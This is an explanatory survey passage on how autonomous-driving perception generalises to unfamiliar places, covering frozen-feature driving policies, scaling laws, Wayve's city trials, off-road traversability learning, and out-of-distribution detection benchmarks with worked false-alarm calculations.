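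Engineers usually freeze the pretrained model and train a much smaller network on top, so recordings from one summer in one region can't erase features that would matter in snow. But the small network can still learn to rely on the wrong features.

Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026), in *See Less, Drive Better*, try to prevent this. They take features from BLIP-2, a frozen vision-language model, which gives a separate description of each patch of the camera image. These descriptions overlap heavily because each patch's features also carry information about the rest of the scene. Only 17 of 64 independent directions in the features account for 90 per cent of their variation. A small driving policy trained on all the patches can therefore latch on to accidental patterns. The method, Stochastic Patch Selection, has three steps:

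1. For each frame, a program picks half of the patches at random.
2. BLIP-2 computes features for those patches only, and zeros replace the rest. The remaining patches keep their positions.
3. The policy learns to steer and control its speed from what is left. The selection changes with every frame, so it can't depend on any one patch.

Mallak and colleagues trained the policy on rural roads in summer, by day and in dry weather, with other cars present. They tested it in 14 other scenarios with a different season, weather, time of day or type of road, or with animals on the road. All 14 were simulations built from about two hours of real driving. The score is the share of a roughly 20-second drive that the policy completed without leaving its lane, getting dangerously close to something or turning more than 30 degrees off course. The baseline, Drive Anywhere, uses the same BLIP-2 features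 without dropping any.

| Scenarios | No pretrained model | Drive Anywhere | Patch selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 rural | 54% | 92% | 95% |
| 6 urban | 56% | 74% | 84% |
| All 14 | 55% | 84.2% | 90.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the pretrained features, which both methods share. Patch selection added about 6 points on average and 20 in the scenario where it helped most, an urban street on a dry summer day. It also made the system 2.4 times faster. The 90.4 per cent is slightly inflated, because Mallak and colleagues tested nine versions on these scenarios and highlighted the best. The other eight scored between 79.5 and 89.7 per cent, and seven of them beat the baseline.

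The test measures lane keeping and obstacle avoidance. A policy can steer around an animal without recognising it, and the score does not depend on reading signs or traffic lights. Mallak and colleagues also had the policy drive a real Lexus, without further training, on a park road and in an underground garage. They describe both drives as successful but do not report how often the safety driver intervened, so the drives add little to the simulated results.

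### Scaling laws

Developers often expect a model to improve steadily as they add data. A scaling law describes this improvement with a formula, typically

error = *c* + *a* · *N*^(−*b*),

where *N* is the amount of training data and *c* is the error that no amount of data removes. If *b* is 0.2, ten times as much data removes 37 per cent of the error above *c*.

Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) varied model size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. The models predict how traffic will move and plan the car's path, so the study does not test perception. Larger training runs improved closed-loop driving as well as predictions on recordings. As computation increased, the best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the best amount of data. If computation is proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data, then with ten times as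 much computation, the best model would be about four times as large and trained on about two and a half times as much data. The abstract gives no separate result for cities outside the training data.

Such a result matters because a curve measured at home can fall smoothly while the error in a new place hardly changes. Suppose scenes of type *i* make up a share *p*ᵢ of driving at home and *q*ᵢ in the new place, and the model makes an error in a share *e*ᵢ of them. Then

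home error = ∑ *p*ᵢ *e*ᵢ and new-place error = ∑ *q*ᵢ *e*ᵢ.

Each *e*ᵢ depends mainly on how many examples of that type the model has trained on, which is *N* · *p*ᵢ. If auto-rickshaws never appear at home, their *p*ᵢ is zero, and *N* · *p*ᵢ stays at zero however large *N* becomes. As an invented example, suppose extra data cuts the error on familiar scenes from 5 to 2 per cent but leaves it at 90 per cent on scenes with auto-rickshaws, which make up a fifth of the new place:

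| | Home | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22.0% |
| After | 2% | 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 90% = 19.6% |

The error falls by 60 per cent at home but by only 11 per cent in the new place. In reality, better recognition of cars might help a little with auto-rickshaws, but a home test can't measure how much. If the home test also uses streets from the training data, the curve partly measures how well the model has memorised those streets, and Poh and colleagues found that such memorisation raises planning scores.

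Studies that add variety to the training data are more relevant to new places. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes a robotics study by Lin and colleagues in which performance followed nearly a power law as they added more kinds of environments and objects, and the robots also did better in unfamiliar settings. In driving, Zheng and colleagues found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026). A developer could test directly whether broader data helps in new places by training on 5, 10, 20 and 40 cities, with the same total hours each time, and plotting the error in cities left out of all four runs.

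### Wayve's drives in new cities

Wayve has gone furthest in relying on broad data. In a post about a roadshow through 90 cities, Wayve (2025) argues that a single model can work across continents, vehicles and driving cultures. Slides from Wayve appear to show that it had no training data from 14 per cent of the roadshow cities, including Varese in Italy. For another 47 per cent, including Seattle and Vancouver, it had only limited data from partners. If the percentages refer to all 90 cities, the model had no training data from about 13 of them.

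Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, later wrote that the company has driven "zero-shot" in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, with a model trained on data from over 70 countries. The fund defines zero-shot as driving without first fine-tuning the model for the city, so a city can count even if the training data includes recordings from it. The 13 or so cities without any data are therefore better evidence than the 500 on whether local data is necessary.

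Wayve's move to the United States suggests some local data still helps. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, the company first tested its British model there without American data. It then collected 500 hours of American driving over eight weeks, and Autonomous Vehicle International reports that performance afterwards approached the British level. The new data included right turns on red and freeway merges. Ten cars driving eight hours a day could record that much in about a week, so it is a small amount for a whole country. Wayve also says training on British, American and German data together worked better than training on local data alone.

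These are Wayve's own results, and they measure the whole driving system, so they can't show how well its perception transferred. They also come mainly from wealthy countries with well-marked roads. Wang and colleagues cite Wayve's work as evidence that large models can transfer to cities similar enough to their training data, but say that cities with distinctly different traffic still require local demonstrations. If so, Seattle is a much easier test for a model trained in Britain and Germany than Bangalore would be. Even if Wayve's model needed no training data from Bangalore, the company would still need labelled recordings from there to confirm that.

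Smaller teams can get some of this variety from public data. The chip maker NVIDIA offers a dataset with 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities, in 310,895 clips of 20 seconds. All the clips have camera and lidar data, and about half also have radar. The dataset covers many more places than most driving datasets, but it averages only about 41 minutes per city. At 40 km/h, that is 28 km of driving, which has about a 5 per cent chance of including something that occurs once every 500 km on average. The dataset is therefore better for adding variety to training than for preparing a model for a particular city.

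### Driving policies trained in one town

Huang and colleagues found an example of failed transfer when they trained driving policies in Town 2 of the CARLA simulator, a compact European-style town with single-lane roads, and tested them in four other towns. Vision-language models helped calculate the rewards for two of the policies, VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL. A third, ChatScene-PPO, was rewarded for driving smoothly. The table shows the share of routes each policy completed.

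| Policy | Town 2, new routes | Average of four other towns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 14.3% |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 6.8% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 5.8% |

The policy that performed best in its training town performed worst in the new towns, although the ranking is uncertain. With ten routes per town and three training runs, the averages correspond to about 17, 8 and 7 completed routes out of 120. Nine of ChatScene-PPO's 17 were in Town 1. DriveVLM-RL still collided at lower speeds in the new towns, averaging 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the other two policies.

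The policies failed because the towns had different roads, including motorways in Town 4 and roads on several levels in Town 5. The simulator gave every policy a correctly labelled view of the surroundings from above, so perception errors didn't cause these failures.

The experiment is weak evidence against broad training data because its policies were trained in only one town. They couldn't distinguish what is true of roads in general from what is true of Town 2. If every road there has one lane, for instance, training doesn't penalise a policy for treating the whole width of the road as its own lane. The vision-language models had learned from a wide range of images, but they only rated scenes from Town 2 during training and played no part in the driving afterwards, so the policy could learn from them only about situations that occurred there. Training on two, three and then four towns,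 with the same total amount of practice, and testing on the fifth would show how much variety helps.

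## Driving off-road without maps or fleet data

Off-road, a vehicle has none of the paved roads, lanes and signs that a developer can usually expect in a new city, even without recordings from there. No commercial fleet has driven the ground before, and satellite positioning is often unreliable, according to *AlphaTruck* (2026), which presents a one-fifth-scale off-road test vehicle. Stuart Young managed RACER, the off-road driving programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. In AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*, he says his teams will never have enough data because the range of situations is too large.

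### From naming objects to judging terrain

On a paved road, identifying what is in front of a car is mostly enough to tell whether it can drive there. *RoadRunner* (Frey, Patel and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason most road research is about recognising things like lanes, cars and signs. Off-road, identifying an object helps much less. A bush may bend under the bumper or hide a rock. Mud and firm dirt can both look flat and brown, and the surface of a pool doesn't show how deep it is. Army researchers quoted in *US military developing off-road autonomous navigation data set* (Butcher, 2021) add that tall grass can hide holes.

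Guaman Castro, Triest and colleagues point out in *How Does It Feel?* (2022) that a system that only looks for tall obstacles mistakenly treats concrete, sand and mud as equally passable, and tall rocks, grass and bushes as equally impassable.

Off-road systems estimate traversability, meaning how difficult or risky a patch of ground is for a particular vehicle to cross. Traversability also depends on speed. According to *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026), a map that ignores speed may mark a ditch as impassable even though a fast vehicle could jump it, and can't show that a vehicle should slow down on a bumpy track.

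### Learning from shaking

A vehicle can measure how rough the ground is by driving over it, but by then it is too late to choose another path. It has to learn what rough ground looks like from a distance. Guaman Castro and colleagues trained a model to do this without labelled images:

1. A person drives an all-terrain vehicle over varied ground while it records camera images and its own acceleration.
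2. A program combines the images into a map seen from above, with the colour and height of the ground in cells 2 centimetres wide.
3. For each moment of the drive, the program cuts out the 2-by-2-metre patch under the vehicle. The front cameras can't see this patch at that moment, so its appearance comes from images they took earlier.
4. The program computes a roughness score from the last second of vertical acceleration and attaches it to the patch, along with the vehicle's speed.
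5. A network learns to predict the score from the patch and the speed.
6. On a new drive, the network scores the ground ahead seven or eight times a second. The planner looks for a path that is smooth and still leads towards the goal.

The roughness score adds up the strength of the shaking, *S*, over frequencies *f* from 1 to 30 hertz:

roughness = ∫₁³⁰ *S*(*f*) d*f*

The researchers chose this frequency range because its roughness scores agreed best with the difficulty ratings that three people gave 220 five-second drives (a correlation of 0.66). Unlike the pseudo-labels in self-training, the roughness scores come from an accelerometer, so they don't share the model's errors.

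The training data came from TartanDrive, a dataset with about five hours of rough driving, from which Guaman Castro and colleagues used 15,000 frames. They compared the result with a system that treated anything taller than half a metre as an obstacle, and counted how often the safety driver had to intervene:

| Course | Length | Obstacle height only | With learned roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 400 m | 7 | 3 |
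| Blue | 3,150 m | 9 | 6 |
| Green | 950 m | 11 | 7 |

In total, interventions fell from 27 to 16, but the vehicle still needed one every 280 metres at a target speed of only 3.5 metres per second.

The model was also less reliable at speeds that were rare in its training data. On one 200-metre trail, the measured roughness rose steadily as speed increased from 3 to 10 metres per second, but the predicted roughness stopped rising at 7.

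Shaking doesn't capture every difficulty, since a vehicle in deep sand may ride smoothly while its wheels spin. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026) lists other signals researchers have used, including sound and slip, which is the difference between the commanded and actual motion. It also notes that vibration and traction don't directly reflect how much energy a vehicle uses.

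The vehicle gets labels only for ground it has driven on, which is a more basic limit. Because it has no labels for obstacles it must avoid, such as trees, Guaman Castro and colleagues kept a separate rule for tall obstacles. The labels are also specific to one vehicle, so to use the model on a different robot, the researchers trained it further on 9,500 frames from that robot. *FLINT* (2026) compares three ways of turning a driven path into labels and finds that extending the labels from the wheel tracks to the rest of the same surface helps.

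### Adapting within seconds

*SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024) lets a vehicle learn how rough different kinds of ground are from how much it shakes while driving. An image model pretrained on other data describes the ground, and the vehicle stores this description with its speed and the roughness it measured. It scores the ground ahead using similar examples in its memory, and treats the score as less certain if it finds few. When the memory is full, it discards an example of the most common kind of ground rather than the oldest example, so an hour on gravel doesn't erase what it learned about grass.

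Before the first drive, a person clicks on a tree in one recorded image, and the system permanently stores that appearance as very rough. It also avoids anything that doesn't look like a type of ground it has stored. In one test, the vehicle had no experience of grass and rated it as too difficult, but within ten seconds of driving on grass, it could distinguish short grass from riskier vegetation.

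Sivaprakasam and colleagues compared several systems over five laps of a course. These are the totals, with speeds averaged over the laps:

| System | Interventions | Poor choices of route | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed rules about terrain shape | 23 | 7 | 4.7 m/s |
| *How Does It Feel?* | 19 | 4 | 4.0 m/s |
| Velociraptor, trained in advance on human driving | 4 | 8 | 4.8 m/s |
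| *SALON*, low roughness limit | 3 | 2 | 3.6 m/s |
| *SALON*, higher roughness limit | 4 | 2 | 4.4 m/s |

*SALON* needed about as many interventions as Velociraptor with a tiny fraction of the training data, but it drove more slowly. The first lap is the fairest test of unfamiliar ground, because all five systems followed the same course. On that lap, both versions of *SALON* needed two interventions and Velociraptor needed one. *How Does It Feel?* did little better than the hand-designed rules here, but its computing demands meant it had to run with a shorter range.

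### Learning from human drivers

A more recent system learns which ground to avoid from the paths people choose. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) trained one network on two tasks, using about four hours of human driving (roughly 100,000 frames) from two sites in all four seasons.

In the first task, the network fills gaps in its map. A program builds a fuller map from the whole recording, including measurements taken after the vehicle got closer, and the network is trained to predict this map from the earlier measurements alone. It learns, for example, what usually lies behind a bush at the edge of a trail.

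The second task is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from people's behaviour what they were trying to avoid. The planner proposes a path to a point that the human driver reached 50 metres later. Training raises the penalty for ground that only the planner's path crosses and lowers it for ground that only the human's path crosses. Over many examples, the planner's paths become more like the human ones.

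Triest and colleagues trained the network on part of the first site and tested it on the rest of that site and on all of the second. The score measures how far the planned path was from the human one, so a lower score is better.

| Method | First site, new areas | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| Learned costs, without filling gaps | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Filled map with a hand-designed cost formula | 1.46 | 1.40 |
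| Filled map with learned costs | 1.39 | 1.40 |

Filling in the map helped at both sites. Learning the costs helped at the first site, but at the second it did no better than a hand-designed formula whose weights the researchers had tuned on human driving. The learned costs may therefore have fitted the first site more closely than the second. The researchers did not train a model at the second site for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the move itself reduced accuracy.

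Triest and colleagues also drove a full-size vehicle over a snowy 1.4-kilometre course at the first site. A simpler network that didn't fill in the map needed four interventions. The full system needed two, both because of collisions, and a cautious version needed one and had no collisions. The hand-designed formula also needed one and was the fastest, but it had a collision. With so few interventions, the ranking could easily change in another run.

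The clearest difference appeared at a group of traffic cones, which were not in the training data. The standard version planned a path straight through them, while the cautious version drove around them into the grass. It used conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst outcomes that the model considers possible. Suppose the model is certain that a patch of grass has a cost of 0.3. For the cones, it gives an 80 per cent chance of a cost of 0.1 and a 20 per cent chance of 0.9:

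| | Average cost | Average of the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cones | 0.26 | 0.90 |

A planner that uses the ordinary average would drive through the cones, and one that uses CVaR would drive over the grass. CVaR steers the planner away from the cones only if the model's predictions about them are uncertain. If those predictions were wrong but had high confidence, the average and the CVaR for the cones would be equally low.

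### Off-road datasets

Public off-road datasets are small. TartanDrive contains five hours of data, while NVIDIA's road dataset contains 1,727 hours. The US Army Research Laboratory helped develop two other off-road datasets, RUGD and RELLIS-3D. RUGD, released in 2019, contains labelled images, and RELLIS-3D adds labelled lidar data and recordings from a full set of sensors. Frey and colleagues praise the quality of the labels in both but consider the datasets too small and too uniform to prepare a model for varied terrain.

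After terrain is labelled "grass" or "mud", someone still has to decide what that label means for a given vehicle. TartanDrive records the vehicle's motion, so researchers can compute roughness from it and later change how they define roughness without relabelling the data.

A RACER vehicle collected four terabytes of sensor data an hour, according to DARPA (2022), but Young says the programme collected less than it had expected to. Young also says that the variety of the data matters as well as the volume.

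### DARPA's RACER programme

DARPA's RACER program began in 2021 and was nearly over in January 2026. DARPA wanted software that could drive off-road at least as fast as a person. It gave every team the same vehicle, a two-tonne buggy based on the Polaris RZR, so that differences in results would come from the software. In the second phase, it added a 12-tonne tracked vehicle to test whether the same software could drive both.

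Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the University of Washington took part in the first phase of DARPA's RACER program. The Carnegie Mellon team tested in western Pennsylvania and at an off-road park in Ohio before going to the Mojave Desert, according to NREC's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022).

DARPA held eight experiments. It published figures for the first in *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022), for the third in *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) and for the fourth in *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024):

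| Experiment | Place | Autonomous driving | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, spring 2022 | Fort Irwin, California | Over 40 runs of about 2 miles | Just under 20 mph |
| 3, March 2023 | Fort Irwin, California | Over 55 runs, 246 miles | About 25 mph |
| 4, late 2023 | Training areas in Texas | Over 30 runs, over 150 miles | 30 mph |

The average speed was much lower than the top speed. The third experiment covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 mph. Young had said the initial goal was to match the pace of an Abrams tank, which averages about 17 mph. The distances were also very short compared with road driving, where Waymo's fleet covers 246 miles in less than a minute.

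The fourth experiment is the most relevant to driving in a new place. The two teams had never operated at the Texas site, had no sensor data from it and got no practice before the official runs, though they could improve their software during the experiment. DARPA reports that their vehicles completed courses of 3 to 10 miles with ditches and creek crossings, and did equally well at night. It doesn't say how many runs failed or how often people intervened, so we can't tell from its figures how much worse the vehicles did in Texas than on familiar ground. DARPA also gives no number for its claim that people had to intervene less in the third experiment than before.

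*RoadRunner*, by Frey and colleagues, who received some funding from DARPA, describes X-Racer, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's off-road system. X-Racer works without an HD map or satellite positioning, tracks its own movement with lidar and motion sensors, and drives at up to 15 metres per second (34 mph). But it takes over half a second to turn sensor data into a traversability map, and at top speed the vehicle travels more than 7.5 metres in that time.

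Frey and colleagues trained a faster network, RoadRunner, on X-Racer's output. For each moment of a drive, they combined X-Racer's estimates from a 60-second window, including later ones made from closer up. RoadRunner needs 140 milliseconds, or 2.1 metres of travel at the same speed, and it reduced the error in traversability by 52 per cent. But that error is measured against X-Racer's combined estimates, so if X-Racer misjudges a type of bush even from close up, RoadRunner learns the same mistake and the measured error doesn't include it.

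In *RACER's finish line* (2026), Young says that retraining a model for a new environment used to take weeks and now takes a day. DARPA also says the system becomes more cautious when something seems wrong, as a driver slows down on seeing a badly parked car and orange cones. The cone test in *TravSUITE* shows that such caution can work, but it used a different system.

Young's statement is the only source for the one-day figure. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* repeats the figure and attributes it to him. Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* adds that the final experiment demonstrated the rapid retraining, whereas DARPA's announcement says only that the experiment proved the perception architecture. DARPA doesn't state how much new data the retraining requires, whether the one day includes collecting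 that data, or how well the retrained model performs.

The claim is plausible, because a system that makes its own labels avoids the slowest step, and a vehicle can record four hours of driving in a morning. But a model retrained in a day may not perform as well as one retrained over weeks. DARPA could show whether it does by publishing the number of interventions on one unfamiliar course before retraining, after one day of retraining and after several weeks.

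### What carries over to roads

Developers of self-driving road cars can also use later measurements to label earlier images. If a car's camera records a dark patch 60 metres ahead, the car can soon detect whether it was a shadow or a pothole and label the earlier image without human help. This would be most useful on unpaved roads. It could also help with the muddy Indian verges that a model trained on Cityscapes mistook for road, if a local driver occasionally drove on them. Sivaprakasam and colleagues tested *SALON* on data from a wheelchair in a city, where it learned within five seconds that cobbles were rougher than smooth pavement.

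A car can't learn everything it needs to know on a road from physical experience. It can't learn to avoid pedestrians by hitting them, so it still needs labelled examples or a general rule to avoid anything unfamiliar. Physical experience also doesn't show where a car is allowed to drive, since a bicycle lane may be smooth but still forbidden.

Off-road trials also tolerate far more errors. There are few bystanders, and DARPA distinguishes obstacles that can severely damage a vehicle from those that do little harm. The best results in *TravSUITE* included one intervention in 1.4 kilometres. At that rate, a robotaxi that drives 200 kilometres a day would need about 140 interventions in that day.

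Some off-road behaviour would be dangerous in traffic. The cautious version of *TravSUITE* takes fewer risks when the vehicle is moving fast and more when it is making little progress. This can free a vehicle that has stopped in front of harmless tall grass. But a car on a street may have stopped because people are crossing in front of it, and it must not take more risks the longer it waits.

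## Detecting unfamiliar conditions while driving

In the *TravSUITE* test, the cautious planner avoided the traffic cones because the model's predictions about them were uncertain. A self-driving car on a street needs a similar warning when it encounters something its training data did not cover, but its model may be wrong and still confident. Engineers therefore add a monitor that estimates how unfamiliar the input is, and rules for what the car should do when the estimate is too high.

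### Scores for unfamiliar input

Most monitors calculate a number for each frame, object or pixel and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The simplest one uses the classifier's own confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed flagging an input if its maximum softmax probability is low. Written so that a higher score means less familiar, this is

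*S* = 1 − max *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the probability of class *k*. As the earlier auto-rickshaw example showed, an object that matches every class badly can still get a low score.

**Energy** avoids part of this problem by using the raw scores *z*ₖ from before the softmax step:

*E* = −ln ∑ e^(*z*ₖ).

The energy is low if at least one class has a high raw score. The following table extends the earlier invented example with three classes:

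| Object | Raw scores: car, cyclist, background | Softmax score *S* | Energy *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 9, 1, 0 | 0.0005 | −9.0 |
| Auto-rickshaw | 3, 1, 0 | 0.16 | −3.2 |
| Object that matches no class | −7, −9, −10 | 0.16 | 6.8 |
| Hand cart | 0, 1, 4 | 0.06 | −4.1 |

The auto-rickshaw and the object that matches no class have the same softmax score, but their energies differ by 10. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example, in which a familiar and an unfamiliar image had softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Energy fails when an unknown object strongly resembles a known class. For example, if the hand cart's raw score for background were 9, it would have the same energy as the ordinary car.

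**Distance to training features** does not depend on the class probabilities. The Mahalanobis distance, which engineers can use to compare whole images from two cities, also works on a single object or patch. PixOOD, a more recent method, stores 1,000 typical feature patterns for each class. For each patch of a new image, it combines the distance to the nearest pattern with the raw class score and calculates

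*S* = 1 − max *F*_c(*r*_c).

Here *r*_c measures how well the patch fits class *c*, and *F*_c is the share of known patches of that class that fit no better. If only 2 per cent of road patches fit "road" as badly as this one or worse, and the share is even lower for every other class, the score is 0.98. A distance score can miss a hand cart whose planks look like a fence. It can also raise false alarms, for example after a camera change or for a rare truck that the system recognises correctly.

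**Disagreement among several models** (an ensemble) works because separately trained models often make different guesses where they have little data. Their disagreement is

*I* = *H*(average of the predictions) − average of *H*(each prediction),

where *H* is entropy. Suppose one model is certain that an object is a car and another is certain that it is background. Their averaged prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69, and each model's own entropy is 0, so *I* is 0.69. If both models give 50–50, *I* is 0, because they agree that the image is ambiguous. Like networks that vote on pseudo-labels, models trained on the same recordings can also agree on a wrong answer. Running five models also takes about five times as much computing.

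### Obstacles without a class name

A car can avoid hitting a hand cart without identifying it. Its software can divide the space around the car into small cells and estimate which ones contain something solid. When a lidar pulse returns from 20 metres away, the cells along its path are probably empty and the cell where it ended is probably occupied. The software combines evidence from successive pulses, so if one return makes a cell 70 per cent likely to be occupied, three independent returns make it 93 per cent likely. Anything solid that stands above the ground in the car's path counts as an obstacle, even if the detector labelled it background.

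Lidar's main limit is its number of laser beams. The beams of KITTI's lidar are about 37 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so an object 15 centimetres high has only about a 40 per cent chance of being hit. At 20 metres the gap shrinks to 15 centimetres and a beam will nearly always hit the object. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 23 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and firm braking, so it may detect the object too late. Steam, spray and tall grass cause false detections because they reflect laser pulses even though a car can drive through them.

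Two cameras can also measure the distance to an object without identifying it, by comparing where the same point appears in each image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 centimetres apart, a point 30 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between the images. A one-pixel error changes the estimate to about 27 or 33 metres. Many newer systems instead use a network trained to predict from camera images which cells in a grid around the car are occupied. The network doesn't have to identify the hand cart, but it learned from past recordings which shapes fill space, so its accuracy can also drop in a new place.

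A car cannot predict what an object will do next just from knowing that it occupies space. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, point out that an animal on the road requires a different response from lost cargo. Some unfamiliar conditions, such as a flooded road or traffic lights without power, involve no obstacle.

### Anomaly segmentation and its benchmarks

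Anomaly segmentation gives every pixel or lidar point a score for how unlikely it is to belong to a known class. Some methods use the scores described above. Others divide the image into regions and flag any pixel that no region of a known class covers. Many also use outlier exposure, in which engineers paste unrelated objects into street scenes and train the model to make low-confidence predictions for them. In one comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, this raised a detector's average precision from 42.7 to 81.5 but lowered its accuracy on the known classes by about 2 points. It's unclear how well a model trained on pasted objects will detect very different ones.

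Researchers compare methods with three measures:

- **Average precision (AP)** works as it does for object detectors, but counts pixels instead of boxes.
- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unknown pixel scores higher than a random known one. Guessing gives 50 per cent.
- **FPR95** is the share of known pixels that raise a false alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the unknown ones.

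The early benchmarks were small. LostAndFound, from 2016, has nine types of unusual object in German street scenes, according to *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025). Fishyscapes followed in 2019, with one set of artificially inserted objects and another drawn from LostAndFound. SegmentMeIfYouCan, from 2021, uses photographs of scenes that actually contained the unusual objects. Its obstacle track has 327 test images, some taken at night or in snow, with 388 objects on the road.

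Results on these benchmarks have improved greatly. The table compares the softmax score with two recent methods. The Fishyscapes results come from *OoDDINO* (2025). *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists the recent SegmentMeIfYouCan result, which is for MultiShiftSeg.

| Benchmark | Softmax score: AP / FPR95 | Recent method: AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, inserted objects | 26.8 / 23.3% | 95.3 / 0.3% |
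| Fishyscapes, real objects | 40.3 / 10.4% | 93.1 / 0.06% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 15.7 / 16.6% | 95.3 / 0.07% |

Mu and colleagues report that their method scored an AP of 96.6 and an FPR95 of 2.5 per cent on the SegmentMeIfYouCan track for anomalies of all kinds. They trained it partly on images in which familiar objects, such as rubbish bins, had been moved onto the road, so that it would learn to flag misplaced objects as well as strange-looking ones. It did less well on the real Fishyscapes objects, with an AP of 77.8 compared with PixOOD's 93.6. Mu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on context, which helps little with very small, isolated obstacles.

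### Why benchmark scores overstate performance on the road

The obstacle benchmarks count only pixels on or near the road. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this on LostAndFound. When only those pixels counted, their version of PixOOD had an AP of 87.5 and an FPR95 of 1.8 per cent. When they scored the whole image, its AP fell to 0.2 and its FPR95 rose to 70.5 per cent, because it raised false alarms all over the surroundings. They also made PixOOD run at 75 frames a second on a computer suitable for vehicles, but only with images reduced to 640 pixels wide. The LostAndFound scores come from images 2,048 pixels wide, so they don't show how accurate the fast version is.

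Pixel scores also don't show how many objects a detector finds. In the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, the method with the highest AP on the obstacle track, 95.1, had an average F1 score of 57.4 when they counted whole objects. F1 combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. The benchmark also sets the threshold for this count using the correct answers, which a car on the road doesn't have.

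Lidar results are further behind. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) published what they believe is the first public dataset of real road anomalies with labelled lidar points. The best early method, an ensemble, reached an AP of 5.2 and an FPR95 of 58 per cent on its test set. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) raised the AP to 61.3 and cut the FPR95 to 3.3 per cent. They trained their model on artificial lumps, made by raising patches of road in ordinary lidar scans, and adjusted its scores to account for some classes being far more common than others. But their method recovered only 26 per cent of whole objects, about the same as one of the simplest baselines, so most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

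*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, October 2026) is a harder test, with recordings of chairs, ladders, boxes and other objects on and beside roads by day, at night, and in rain and snow. The lidar method LIDO had the lowest FPR95, 32.7 per cent. The method with the highest AP, 12.6, had an FPR95 of 100 per cent, so catching 95 per cent of the unknown points would mean flagging all the known points too. No score was best for every network. With one lidar network, the softmax score had an AUROC of 79 per cent and the energy score 47 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. With another network, energy did better than softmax. Yan and colleagues did not test the method by Li and colleagues, so it may do better here too.

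They also measured how false alarms affect the labelling of known classes. They chose a threshold that caught 95 per cent of unknown points on separate validation scenes, then relabelled every flagged point as unknown. LIDO's mean IoU for the known classes fell from 41.0 to 23.0, because many points that had been labelled correctly were now marked unknown.

False alarms can become more common in a new place. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) tested models trained on German streets with recordings from India and found many false alarms with every method, especially at night. This finding comes from example images, not a count, but it fits the rest of the evidence. A threshold set in Phoenix may therefore be far too sensitive in Bangalore, and a team should check it on ordinary local recordings before relying on it.

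### Rare objects and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if unknown objects are rare. Suppose one frame in 100,000 contains an unknown object, and a detector raises an alarm in 95 per cent of these frames and in 5 per cent of all others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

(0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00019,

or about 1 in 5,000. At 10 frames a second, the car would get a false alarm every two seconds on average.

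The system can combine frames to reduce false alarms, since a real object stays in view. Suppose it raises an alarm only if it detects an unknown object in at least four of five successive frames. If errors in different frames were independent, 97.7 per cent of groups with an unknown object would still raise an alarm, but only 0.003 per cent of groups without one would. False alarms would then come every 4.6 hours instead of every two seconds.

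In practice, a wet patch that looks strange in one frame usually looks strange in the next. Suppose half of the false alarms come from lasting causes like this, and each stays in view for 30 frames. The car would pass one of these causes every two minutes, and comparing five frames would remove almost none of the false alarms they produce. If real unknown objects also stayed in view for 30 frames, the car would meet one only every 83 hours, so there would still be about 2,500 false alarms for each real object.

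The system can also **react only to what lies in its path**. If 5 per cent of the lasting false alarms are in the path, they come every 40 minutes instead of every two. The system could then check whether lidar finds anything solid there, which would rule out shadows and stains. However, the car has to recognise the road to know where its path is, and it may fail to do so in a new place. It also can't ignore everything beside the path, because a cow at the roadside may walk in front of the car.

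A larger share of alarms is real where unknown objects are more common. If one frame in 100 contains an unfamiliar auto-rickshaw, about 16 per cent of the original detector's alarms are real. But the car can't slow down or call for help at every alarm, so the alarms are more useful for choosing which recordings to label and add to the training data.

### Responding to an alarm

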